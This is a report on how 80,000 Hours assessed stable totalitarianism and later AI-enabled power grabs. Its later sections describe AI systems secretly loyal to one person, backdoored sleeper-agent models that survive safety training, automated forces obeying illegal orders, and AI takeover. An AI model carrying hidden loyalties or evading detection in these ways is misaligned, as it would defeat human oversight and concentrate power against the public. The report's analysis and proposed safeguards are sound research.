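# 80,000 Hours on stable totalitarianism and AI-enabled power concentration

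## How 80,000 Hours ranks problems, and its first profile on totalitarianism (2022)

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a career, is a careers advice organisation for people who want to do good through their work. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can help others most with limited time and money. 80,000 Hours keeps a public list of what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Most entries have a problem profile, an article that assesses the problem and explains how strongly 80,000 Hours recommends working on it.

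80,000 Hours published its first profile on stable totalitarianism, Benjamin Hilton's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, in September 2022. The term refers to a regime that seeks control over every part of its subjects' lives and keeps power for centuries, for millennia or forever. The short profile relies on the philosopher Toby Ord to explain why such a regime would matter so much, and on the economist Bryan Caplan to explain why one might arise. The conclusions Hilton could draw from them also depended on how 80,000 Hours compares problems.

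### What the ranking measures

In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, 80,000 Hours gives its aim as finding the problems where one more person can do the most good, given the effort that society already makes. It splits that quantity into three factors in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

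Scale is the good that a full solution would do. Solvability is the fraction of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort. Neglectedness depends on how many people and how much money the problem already has. A newcomer adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.01% to a field of ten thousand. Because the factors multiply, a very high value on one can make up for a low value on another. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice when it leads by four points, and they consider a gap of three or less a close call. They advise treating the totals with great caution, and they weigh other evidence before they recommend anything.

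A problem's place on the list therefore doesn't show how likely it is or whether it would be the worst catastrophe. If one disaster is ten times as likely as another, equally bad and equally hard to prevent, but ten times as many people already work on it, an extra person does the same good in either field. Preventing engineered pandemics ranks high partly because, by 80,000 Hours' figures, it receives $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change receives. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study its causes, but it is a doubtful choice of career because many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

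### Why a regime could count as an existential risk

80,000 Hours gives great weight to people who do not yet exist. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it is far worse if future generations count, because it also prevents them from existing. There could be a million such generations if humanity lasted 100 million years. On this view, losing a good future matters most, and extinction is one way that could happen.

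Another way is to get stuck. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A regime of the last kind wouldn't have to kill anyone after taking power. Its subjects could live ordinary lifespans and raise children for ten thousand years, but it would still be a catastrophe because of what they could never build or become.

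Ord calls such a world an "enforced dystopia" when some people want it and impose it on the rest. He distinguishes it from a dystopia that nobody wants but nobody can escape, and from one that most inhabitants want. In the passages Hilton reproduces in his notes, Ord treats Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can become an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its people. He doubts that either had the means to build a truly lasting regime. He thinks new surveillance technology might supply the means, though encrypted messages and the internet also help rebels.

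Ord counts a regime as an existential catastrophe if its arrival closes off almost all of humanity's potential. The regime need not last millions of years or be impossible to escape. If people come out of it much more likely than before to go extinct or collapse, and unlikely to flourish, it counts even though it ended. If it leaves humanity's chances intact, Ord calls it "a dark age in our story, but not a true existential catastrophe". A tyranny of five centuries could therefore qualify even if one of five thousand years did not. This makes the risk hard to estimate, because a forecaster must judge the condition of the world after the regime as well as the regime's chance of arising. That judgement also depends on ethics. The EA Forum's wiki gives the example of a classical utilitarian, who might count even a permanent version of today's comfortable rich countries as a dystopia, because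 so much more happiness was attainable.

### Caplan's argument

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks whether this was inherent or accidental. Such regimes hardly belong in a book on global catastrophes if they collapse by their nature, but if they fell through bad luck and avoidable mistakes, later rulers could learn to stay in power longer.

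Caplan thinks most of the evidence suggests that totalitarian regimes ended by accident. War removed the Nazis after less than thirteen years. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive policy, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have stayed dictator for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems changed because of their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union disintegrated in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping turned a totalitarian state into an authoritarian one. Caplan rejects the idea that these systems proved unworkable, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

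He argues that new leaders softened largely because free countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials could see best that people there were richer and happier, which exposed future leaders to doubts about their own system. A regime can avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas and falls behind its neighbours, until they can remove it at little risk to themselves.

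A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. It could stagnate safely because it would have no foreign armies to fear and no better-run country for its elite to envy. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be in nearly the same position. Technology could deal with succession more directly. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and life extension might mean that the leader never needed a successor. Caplan thinks better surveillance is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer, because such regimes already controlled dissidents well enough and surveillance doesn't detect doubters at the top.

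Caplan admits that the historical evidence for this is thin, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The evidence supports the claim that these regimes could have lasted longer, but it gives little idea of how often a global one would last a thousand years.

Caplan also imagined a world government forming when states united peacefully and democratically, perhaps to fight environmental damage or terrorism, and decaying later. Bostrom had suggested another route, in which one country uses a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. He posted extracts from the chapter on the economics site Econlib in 2005, three years before the book came out.

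### The 5% estimate

Caplan ends by estimating a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. He also gives four estimates for particular circumstances.

| What the estimate assumes | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew at the time | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to use it as they like | 3% |
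| The same screening exists, under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall over the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Control over genetic screening changes Caplan's estimate of the chance of lasting totalitarianism by a factor of about three, while the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250, so political unification accounts for most of the risk in his scheme. His figures are hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If a single world state brings a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism and the overall chance is 5%, the probability of a single world state can be at most 20%. Perhaps he was picturing a world government under which countries stay formally independent. Otherwise, either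 the 5% is too low for his premises or the 25% is too high.

He offered the numbers, without claiming they were precise, because explicit probabilities show where people disagree and how far new evidence should move them. He repeated the 5% estimate on Econlib in August 2008.

Caplan gave no figure for a single century, the span over which people usually compare such risks. This report converts his estimate to one, using a calculation that neither he nor 80,000 Hours endorsed. Assume for simplicity that the chance *r* of such a regime arising is the same in each of ten centuries. Then 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.05, and *r* is about 0.5% a century. Caplan thought world government improbable in the immediate future, so by his reasoning the chance is below 0.5% in the first century and higher in later ones.

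### Hilton's profile

Hilton graded the problem "sometimes recommended", meaning that work on it could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future, but that 80,000 Hours knew of fewer high-impact openings than for its top problems. This shortage of openings, which is a matter of solvability, kept the grade down. He marked the depth of his research as "exploratory" and gave no numerical scores.

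The risk looked very neglected, since Hilton knew of nobody working on it full time. A problem with at most one full-time worker can score the maximum of 12 points for neglectedness. But 80,000 Hours is reluctant to give the maximum. Without a comprehensive search, it assumes that somebody is spending at least $1 million a year on the problem, which lowers the score to 10. Many people also defend democratic institutions or study dictatorships without calling it work on stable totalitarianism. Under the scoring scheme, this indirect work lowers the impact expected from each additional person.

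Hilton reported that Caplan gave a 5% chance of "perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years", and judged the true risk "much lower" because he thought most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's figure was for a regime that lasts 1,000 years or more, and he gave no probability for an eternal one. Hilton's mistake may come from the same chapter, where Caplan speculates that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

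Part of the disagreement is therefore that Caplan was estimating the chance of a regime lasting 1,000 years, and Hilton the chance of one lasting for ever. If, for illustration, one in ten regimes that reached 1,000 years went on for ever, Caplan's 5% would imply a 0.5% chance of perpetual rule, and Hilton could call that much lower without disputing Caplan's figure. Hilton may have doubted the 5% as well, but he gave neither a number of his own nor a reason that bears on it. Neither quantity is existential risk in Ord's sense, which depends on the prospects that a regime leaves behind.

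Hilton also wrote that Caplan counted surveillance among the advances that could stabilise a regime, although Caplan had said nearly the opposite. Hilton himself wanted more attention to AI, and to surveillance and lie detection, which could help a regime screen out anyone who was not a true believer. He cited Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, who had named robust totalitarianism as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. Caplan wanted to keep states separate, but Hilton thought some increase in global cooperation was probably worth its dangers, because it could help against other catastrophes. He was unsure how to strike the balance. He mostly recommended research to test Caplan's argument and to look for forms of surveillance compatible with privacy and public oversight. He was not sure what the work on AI would look like.

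80,000 Hours gave stable totalitarianism two paragraphs in a June 2020 post on the EA Forum, under the heading "Potential highest priorities". The heading covered issues that 80,000 Hours thought might be as pressing as its top problems but had not investigated enough to know. The EA Forum's wiki reports the same rating for robust totalitarianism, "potential highest priority area", and the wiki's entry *Great power conflict* cites the 2022 list for that category. In the list, 80,000 Hours encouraged perhaps 10–20% of readers to explore newer areas. When a reader, Elskivi, asked on the forum where to find material, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that little existed and that anyone starting out would probably first have to research what might help.

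In March 2024, 80,000 Hours listed stable totalitarianism among its highly neglected issues in *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* (2024), but wrote that it was still unsure how big or tractable the risks were. Stephen Clare's profile gave a probability later that year. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) records that 80,000 Hours replaced the entry in June 2025 with one on AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of the list.

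## Stephen Clare's 2024 profile and its probability estimate

80,000 Hours published a much longer profile, Stephen Clare's *Stable totalitarianism*, on 19 June 2024 and last updated it on 29 October. Clare made his own argument, where Hilton had relied on Caplan's, and gave AI a far larger part in it. He also included a probability estimate, which had risen about a hundredfold by October.

### How a regime could become permanent

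Clare argues that three things have to happen before stable totalitarianism can ruin humanity's whole future. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate the world or a substantial part of it, and entrench itself indefinitely.

Clare finds emergence the most plausible step. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens can't vote for party leaders or legislators. The world is also slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. But Clare reserves the word "totalitarian" for regimes that force the entire population into complete subservience, and most autocracies fall well short of that. The figures suggest that dictators will probably still be around in a few decades, but they are weaker evidence of how many will be totalitarian.

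A regime could dominate by force or by taking over a state or institution that is already powerful. The Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people, the British Empire about 25%, and in the mid-1980s about a third lived under communist governments. Hardly anyone has tried to conquer large territories in the last fifty years, but Clare thinks that is too short a period to be reassuring, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to coerce them with threats alone. A totalitarian party could also take over a great power, or an international institution that governments had strengthened to manage pandemics or AI. Clare shares Caplan's worry about such institutions but, like Hilton, thinks the world may need them and is unsure how to weigh the risk against the need.

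No totalitarian regime has managed to entrench itself permanently so far. Even North Korea's Kim dynasty had lasted only 76 years when Clare wrote. He names three forces that bring such regimes down: outside rivals, resistance at home and the problem of succession. He thinks AI could weaken all three.

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A state with a large enough lead in AI could defeat or intimidate its rivals, then monitor their technical progress to keep them from catching up. At home, surveillance and lie detection could expose a conspiracy before it was ready to act. Autonomous weapons would let a ruler do without soldiers, who have sometimes refused orders they thought unjust.

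Succession is a harder problem, and rulers have tried to put it off. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on life extension in Kazakhstan, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Clare suggests that a dictator could instead give an AI system control of the military, the surveillance network and the cyberweapons, and order it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. The system could copy itself, move to new hardware as the old wore out, and use error-correcting software to stop its goals from drifting.

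Caplan thought surveillance couldn't stop leaders like Khrushchev and Gorbachev from starting to doubt the regime. A regime run by software would have no such leaders. But error correction only preserves what is already in the software. The dictator would first have to give it the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

Clare describes four ways in which all this could come about:

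- A totalitarian government gains a decisive lead over the rest of the world, for instance with an AI system that can stop anyone else from building one like it.
- Governments peacefully hand power to international institutions, to prevent war or the misuse of technology, and the institutions drift or fall into totalitarian hands.
- Someone in a democracy or a global institution uses AI to undermine it and becomes a totalitarian leader.
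- One country is lost. A totalitarian government entrenches itself over its own population for good, while the rest of the world carries on.

The government in the last case could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. Much of the value of the future might survive, but a substantial fraction of humanity would be oppressed indefinitely. Because authoritarian rule is already so common, Clare suspects that a regime entrenched in a single great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

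### The two calculations

Clare estimated the risk by multiplying three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. He changed both the numbers and the steps between the first version and the October 2024 version.

| | First version | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: someone invents an AI system that gives whoever controls it a decisive edge over rivals | 25%: future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible |
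| Who uses it | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench their rule |
| Success | 1%: the state manages to entrench its rule perpetually | 5%: they achieve a decisive advantage over their rivals and entrench their rule |
| Period | "At some point" | Roughly the next century |
| Result | 0.003%, about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, about 1 in 330 |

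The three factors grew by 2.5, about 8 and 5 times, so their product grew a little over a hundredfold. In August 2024, Clare had told 80,000 Hours newsletter readers in *Why Orwell would hate AI* that the chance was "much less than 1%". The October summary says "below 1%". Caplan's 5% works out at half a per cent a century, which is close to the new figure.

The two estimates are for different events, however. The first counted only totalitarian states whose rule never ended. The second counts any leader or group that entrenches itself, so a company's directors or an elected president could qualify, and it doesn't specify how long their rule must last. This broader definition must account for some of the increase, but we can't tell how much because Clare never estimated the new event on his old assumptions. The second estimate also covers only a century instead of all future time, which lowers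 the probability.

Clare also became more pessimistic about the last step, making the advantage permanent, than the move from 1% to 5% suggests, unless "entrench" now means something shorter than forever. In the first version, the 1% applied to a state that already had a decisive advantage. In the second, the 5% covers both winning the advantage and making it permanent. If half of those who tried won the advantage, for example, 10% of the winners would entrench themselves, which is ten times the original chance.

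Because the estimate multiplies three factors, modest disagreements about them can change it a lot. Doubling each factor gives 50% × 50% × 10% = 2.5%, and halving each gives about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,560. Clare says he is very unsure of all three and invites readers to try their own numbers.

Clare's 25% estimate that somebody would try looks low given his own evidence. He expects autocracies to last for decades at least, and he gives examples of rulers who would try almost anything to stay alive and in power. Yet his estimate means that even if AI could keep a ruler in power permanently, there would be a 75% chance that nobody would attempt it. If an attempt were certain, the overall risk would be 1.25%. There could also be several attempts. Four independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one success.

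The calculation probably also leaves out stable totalitarianism in a single country. Its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime that only wants to keep control of its own population may not need. If "rivals" means other states, the 0.3% excludes the outcome that Clare thought might be the most likely.

### Objections to the first figure

Readers on the EA Forum thought 1 in 30,000 was far too low. One of them was David Althaus, whose work with Tobias Baumann on malevolent leaders is on Clare's reading list. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but thought one was considerably more likely to control a smaller, still significant part. He estimated a chance of perhaps more than 1% that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control such a part and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely.

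He also doubted that the rest of the world would unite against such a regime, because autocracies often cooperate. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did, and he saw a loose alliance today between Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. His rough guess was that autocracies account for 20–25% of world output, so a naive extrapolation would give a coalition of them the same share of the future if they never reformed. This is a weak forecast because it assumes that today's shares of output will last indefinitely, and because most of those autocracies aren't totalitarian.

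Another commenter, Mike, replied that these states share no ideology and would probably drift apart if the United States stopped policing the world, much as the victors of the Second World War split into NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Althaus answered that a common hatred of Western secular democracy could hold them together. But Althaus's objection doesn't really depend on a lasting alliance, because Clare's expectation of worldwide resistance is weaker if a few powerful states would stand aside.

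How much a partial loss matters depends on one's ethics. Althaus said that his concern matters much more to people who prioritize preventing extreme suffering. For someone who mainly wants humanity to achieve a very good future, a regime that spoils a fifth of that future is roughly a fifth as bad as losing all of it.

Commenters also asked about the arithmetic. They asked whether the regime needed a decisive edge in AI from the start, whether it could begin as a democracy or a corporation, and what justified putting the chance of perpetual lock-in at only 1%.

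The October version deals best with the regime's origins. The first version had allowed for a state that turned totalitarian after inventing the system, but the phrase "leader or group" now covers companies too. The leader or group also no longer needs an advantage at the start, only at some stage. The 1% figure became 5%, and Clare gives general reasons for keeping it low, such as technical obstacles and unforeseeable social change, but doesn't derive the number from them. He did less to address Althaus's objections. The pathways include the loss of one country, but the calculation apparently doesn't, and the article still contains the sentence Althaus disputed, about other countries' strong incentive to resist. 80,000 Hours told forum readers that it had updated the article in response to feedback but didn't say whose, so it's unclear whether these comments prompted the changes.

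A reader of the 80,000 Hours post thought the definition of totalitarianism was too narrow, because it might not cover a state that allowed some freedoms to millions of people while enslaving or otherwise mistreating 95% of humanity. Clare's revised calculation would count the rulers of such a state if they entrenched themselves, although the profile's title would not describe them. 80,000 Hours later adopted a broader concept, extreme power concentration, which avoids this problem.

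### Whether the world would resist

Clare says the risk is low partly because permanent dictatorship would be so awful that people would try hard to stop it. His estimate depends heavily on this resistance. By his October numbers, there is a 6.25% chance (1 in 16) that the technology arrives and somebody tries to use it. The risk falls to 1 in 330 only because he thinks such an attempt would probably fail. If half of all attempts succeeded, the risk would be about 3%.

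History supports Clare on conquest. The regimes that foreign armies destroyed had all attacked their neighbours. But outsiders have left the Kim dynasty in power for three generations, and for most of that time it has oppressed its own people without invading anyone. The world would probably resist a bid for global domination much harder than it would resist the loss of one country.

Resistance must also come in time, and Clare should expect less from it if the problem is as neglected as he says. He considers counting some of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, as work against totalitarianism, but argues that hardly any of the institutions concerned are thinking about the worst route, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and leads to lock-in. Governments that ignore this danger today may still react when somebody attempts it.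 But by Clare's own account, a country with advanced AI could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and opponents who waited until then would be too late.

People inside such a country may have better prospects than the profile implies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how surveillance algorithms can flag innocent people, which creates grievances and overwhelms the security services with false alarms. When officials adjust the algorithms to reduce false alarms, they miss real opponents, who learn to organise in ways the system doesn't detect, while the regime feels safer than it is. These failures are good reasons to doubt that a ruler could perfect his control with such tools, but weaker reasons to doubt that he could do so with the far more capable systems Clare has in mind.

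### What Clare recommended

Clare thinks one reason to work on the problem is to make sure that the resistance materialises. Few of his readers could win a war or start a revolution, so he looks for smaller contributions they could make.

Clare begins with AI governance, because most and possibly all plausible routes to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI. Countries could limit autonomous weapons so that no one person controls a large army. They could also set up shared institutions that monitor where developers are building advanced AI and can shut systems down remotely. But institutions with those powers are what an aspiring dictator would most like to capture. Clare therefore wants researchers to look for the least intrusive designs and to work out which risks individual states can handle without a global authority.

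Other people could develop technologies that help individuals defend themselves more than they help those who would control them, which the technologist Vitalik Buterin calls defensive accelerationism. Clare's examples include encryption, cybersecurity and tools for detecting manipulative content. He found little work on this beyond Buterin's essay, and some of the tools could also help totalitarian states. Good cybersecurity, for example, could protect a totalitarian state's AI programme from foreign sabotage. Clare's last suggestion is to defend democratic institutions. Think tanks and research centres already spend somewhere between $10 million and $100 million a year on this.

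Althaus was more hopeful about careers in the area. He thought it was no harder to have an impact there than in AI risk, and suggested investigative journalism, laws against money laundering and export controls on AI.

### An "emerging challenge"

80,000 Hours ranked stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", a category it introduced in October 2024. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) reserves the label for problems that 80,000 Hours was still very unsure about but that might matter as much as its top ones. Space governance and the moral status of digital minds were also in this category. Newcomers to such a field might help to shape it, as the pioneers of AI safety had done about a decade earlier, but they might also find few jobs, make no progress or do harm. Clare's profile kept Hilton's grade of "sometimes recommended".

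Clare calls life under a stable totalitarian regime "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction". In assessing the problem's scale, he gives only one reason it might not be among the most important, which is that it seemed less likely than some other catastrophes.

The obvious figures to compare with Clare's estimate were Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020), his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris discussed them with him, including his total of 1 in 6, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported his figure for nuclear war. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum user MichaelA, who went through the list in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's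 existential risk estimates* (2020), found even that surprisingly precise.

| Risk | Estimated chance | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Ord, 2020 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Ord, 2020 |
| Dystopias, nanotechnology and three other dangers combined | 1 in 50 | Ord, 2020 |
| A leader or group entrenched by technology | about 1 in 330 | Clare, October 2024 |
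| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Ord, 2020 |
| Perpetual totalitarian rule, with no time limit | about 1 in 30,000 | Clare, first version |

80,000 Hours had also published its own estimate for AI in Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (August 2022), which put the risk of existential catastrophe at around 10% within 100 years and noted that some experts thought it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. In *Nuclear weapons* (June 2024), Todd wrote that nuclear war carried "some unknown risk of human extinction". 80,000 Hours' later *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, which includes spending data for 2026, cites estimates of extinction risk from pandemics ranging from just over 1 in 10,000 to as high as 1 in 100.

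Clare's revised figure is about a thirtieth of the estimates for AI and a tenth of Ord's for engineered pandemics, so his explanation holds for those two risks, but not for nuclear war. His earlier figure for lasting totalitarianism, 1 in 30,000, was about a thirtieth of Ord's estimate for nuclear catastrophe, while the revised 0.3% is three times Ord's estimate. Yet 80,000 Hours ranked nuclear weapons roughly level with factory farming, which it had just moved up among its top problems. Solvability probably explains the difference, since people who want to reduce nuclear risk can join an established field.

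Even the gap with AI is smaller than it looks. If lasting totalitarianism and extinction are equally bad, the difference between 10% for AI and 0.3% for totalitarianism is worth about three points in 80,000 Hours' scoring, which by itself is still a close call. Clare knew of nobody working on totalitarianism full time, while Hilton had counted about 300 people working directly on existential risks from AI. Neither of them made this comparison, and it matters little that totalitarianism is more neglected if extra people can't make progress on it.

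In the October update, 80,000 Hours judged factory farming less pressing than existential risks that plausibly have a single- or double-digit per cent chance of occurring this century. Clare's 0.3% estimate was below that range, but doubling each of his factors would have given 2.5%, which is within it.

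## The move to AI-enabled power grabs (April to June 2025)

In the spring of 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Over the next fourteen weeks, it published a profile on the risk that people might use AI to seize power, placed that risk near the top of its list of problems, and removed stable totalitarianism from the list.

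### The change of strategy

Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, announced the decision on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but its staff would now spend less time on everything else. They would do little or no research into careers unconnected with AI, and readers could assume that new articles on other subjects would stop for the foreseeable future, though the old ones would stay online. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, told listeners that a third of the previous year's interviews had been about AI and that over 80% would be in 2025.

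The reasons were mostly about timing. Bowerman thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them, and 80,000 Hours believed it could help more people do that. 80,000 Hours has since become less confident about the date. The website version of the announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, and now refers to AGI within the next decade. 80,000 Hours considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it considers neither more than 50% likely.

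A forum commenter called Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AI and keep the old one for people with other priorities. Rocky argued that even someone who expects AGI in five years needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work now. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that such work was still in scope where it affected how AI turned out. Staff would judge potential projects by how much they helped AI go well, whether or not they were about AI.

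Caplan's case about totalitarianism focused on world government and genetic screening, so much of it would have done badly by that standard. Clare's argument already depended on AI, so 80,000 Hours could keep its core while changing the article's subject.

### The profile and its source

Cody Fenwick (2025) wrote 80,000 Hours' new profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, published on 24 April. He described its depth as "exploratory", as Hilton had done in 2022, and said he had drawn most of it from one paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Hadshar later rewrote the profile as *Extreme power concentration* (2025).

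Davidson works at Forethought, a small research organisation he set up with two others and William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours podcast released a long interview with him on the day the paper appeared. The new entry relied heavily on recent work by people close to 80,000 Hours, and outside critics had only a couple of months to examine the paper before the list changed.

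Davidson starts from the fact that even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes and fight for him, and has to keep enough of them content because they could back somebody else. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems would not have that problem. Clare had made the same point about autonomous weapons, and Davidson applies it to the companies that build AI. Hundreds of people now help develop a leading model, and any of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person. If AI systems did the research, one executive could make that attempt without involving any other human.

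Davidson also expects few companies to remain at the frontier. Developing a leading model is expensive, while serving one more customer costs very little, which tends to favour a monopoly. The first company to automate its own research might then turn a small lead into a very large one within about a year. Governments might also merge the remaining projects for security reasons. He says only that a single dominant project run by one person is plausible.

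### Three routes to power

In Fenwick's first route, people inside an AI company seize control. They might do it through systems that the government, the armed forces and the rest of the economy have come to rely on, or they might keep their most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gather enough wealth and resources to overcome everyone else. This route has the weakest historical support. Davidson compares it to Britain's use of industrial technology to overpower other countries and build an empire, but he concedes that it would be new for a group to develop technology quickly inside a country and use it to overthrow that country's government.

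The second route is a military coup. Davidson counts more than 200 successful coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. An American officer who proposed a coup today would alarm his colleagues before recruiting anyone, but automated forces might not resist. Davidson fears that armies will treat AI like a tank, as equipment that does what its operator wants while the operator answers for any crime. That rule becomes dangerous once machines can carry out a whole operation by themselves, because they would also follow an illegal order from the top. Fenwick adds that a foreign government might gain control of such forces.

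The third route is autocratisation, in which a political leader, elected or not, uses AI to remove the limits on his power, for instance by turning surveillance and law enforcement against the opposition. This route is the easiest to imagine because leaders already do this without AI. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez won office, and it lost nearly all its checks and balances over the next two decades. Rulers of autocracies have fewer limits left to remove. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview from August, Davidson put China and Russia at "very large risk" because their leaders had already taken about half the necessary steps.

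These routes can overlap, because Fenwick defines the first by who seizes power and the others by how they do it. An AI company's leaders could, for example, stage a coup with military systems their company had supplied. Fenwick changed the emphasis by giving these leaders their own route. Hilton and Clare had written mainly about dictators and states, while Fenwick began with private citizens.

### Secret loyalties

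Fenwick and Davidson both worry about AI systems that appear to serve the public but are loyal to one person or a small group. Most checks on power depend on somebody noticing its misuse. Voters, judges and generals can resist a leader who openly demands obedience, but they may see no reason to resist systems that seem to follow the law. By the time the systems' loyalty became clear, they might be running much of the government and the army. If AI systems also built their successors, one act of tampering could affect all the later ones.

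As evidence that this may be possible, Fenwick cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. Those models are still very different from a system that advances somebody's political interests undetected for years. Davidson said in spring 2025 that models were not yet clever enough to do that and that thorough testing would probably expose them.

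Davidson nevertheless thinks secret loyalties are technically more plausible than AI systems that develop and hide harmful goals of their own, because a skilled team might be working to create and conceal a secret loyalty, while the other kind of deception arises by accident. But a secret loyalty in one company's models gives little reason to expect one in a rival's. He told AXRP that two independent developers could inspect each other's systems, and that an army could use systems from both so that one could shut the other down.

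Fenwick also recommends inspections for hidden loyalties. He wants AI companies to monitor how their staff use the most powerful models and to publish the rules models are supposed to follow. He says military systems should refuse to take part in coups and should require several people to authorise extreme actions. He would also like companies to share powerful AI widely enough that no small group has exclusive access, though he warns that wide access brings its own dangers.

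These proposals give readers more to do than Clare's profile did. For instance, an engineer or a civil servant can work on monitoring a company's models. Under 80,000 Hours' framework, this should raise the problem's solvability, though Fenwick doesn't give a solvability score or make the comparison with Clare's profile.

### The June list

80,000 Hours announced its new list on 26 June 2025. Until then, its AI profile had mainly covered AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests take power from people. 80,000 Hours still considered takeover very pressing but wrote that more issues had "come into view" as AI advanced. It placed Fenwick's profile near the top of the list and removed the entry for stable totalitarianism, which had been an "emerging challenge" since October.

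80,000 Hours rearranged much of the list at the same time. It replaced the separate categories with a single ranking and put nuclear weapons under great power conflict. It also removed three entries on general ways of solving problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, because they were hard to rank against the problems themselves. The emerging issues now centred on AI and included gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. In its later review of the period, 80,000 Hours said it had also updated the order in line with the views of researchers on global catastrophic risks.

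80,000 Hours gave two reasons for replacing the entry on totalitarianism. It wanted an article on the scenarios it thought most likely to be severe and urgent, in which people use AI to concentrate power. It also worried about small groups that gain dangerous amounts of control without being totalitarian in the traditional sense. The new subject therefore leaves out a world government that becomes totalitarian without AI, and includes, say, a company's owners who control a country's economy and army but don't care how its people live or what they believe.

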